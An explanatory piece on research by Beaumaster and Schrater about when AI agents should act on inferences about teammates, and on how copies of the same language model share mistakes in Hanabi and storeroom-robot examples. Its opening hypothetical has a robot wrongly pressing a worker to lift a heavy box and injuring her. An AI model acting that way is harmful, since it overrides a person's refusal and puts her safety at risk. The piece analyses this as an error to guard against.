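Suppose a robot thinks a worker refused to lift a box because it was too heavy, so it fetches a hoist. If the robot is wrong, it wastes only a little time. Let acting on a correct guess score 1, acting on a wrong guess score ℓ, and doing nothing score 0. Here ℓ might be −0.25, so fetching the hoist is worthwhile if the robot is right more than 20% of the time. If it instead thinks she is merely reluctant and urges her to lift the box, a mistake could injure her. With ℓ at −4, it would have to be right more than 80% of the time. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these two mistakes.

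Beaumaster and Schrater found large differences of this kind in simulated teams. In one task, a coordinator gave jobs to 12 workers who followed hidden rules. The accuracy it needed for its interventions to be worthwhile rose from 66% to 78% as mistakes became more harmful. Seven programs that inferred the rules were right only 42% to 53% of the time. Acting on their inferences was still better than doing nothing in 33 of 35 cases, because fewer than 0.4% of their errors were of the harmful kind.

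In two cases in Hanabi, by contrast, a program's beliefs were accurate enough to pass the threshold, but the team did worse by acting on them than it would have by ignoring them. The players all used the same inferences, so they made the same mistakes, and nobody could save a card that the others had misjudged.

Suppose three storeroom robots each have a 20% chance of failing to realise that a worker can't lift a box, and any one of them can fetch the hoist. All three will fail 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. But shared mistakes are an advantage if the job goes wrong whenever any robot misjudges her, because that would happen 20% of the time instead of 49%.

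Copies of the same language model make nearly the same mistakes. In another Hanabi test, Beaumaster and Schrater had models infer how teammates used hints. When the models had evidence to go on, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about 11% of the time, and three copies were all wrong 9% of the time. Three independent observers with the same accuracy would all be wrong only 0.15% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and three copies were all wrong 16% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was much more accurate, but extra copies of it added very little.

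Beaumaster and Schrater suggest testing how a model's mistakes affect the team before using the model. Their method inserts chosen wrong beliefs into a simulation, one or two at a time, and measures the damage. It then combines these measurements with how often the model makes each mistake and how often mistakes occur together. In a further test of the seven programs with three levels of cost, a rule based on accuracy rejected all 21 combinations, while this method approved 19 on average. The method missed some benefits when a model made many related mistakes at once.

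The teams in these experiments were simulated, and no team member refused a proposal. Beaumaster and Schrater also found shared mistakes in human judgements, but in tasks such as image labelling and forecasting. Shared mistakes could be a particular problem with refusals, because every robot in the storeroom hears the same "no". If three copies of a robot agree that the worker is reluctant, they will probably learn more by offering her a light box than by consulting a fourth copy.
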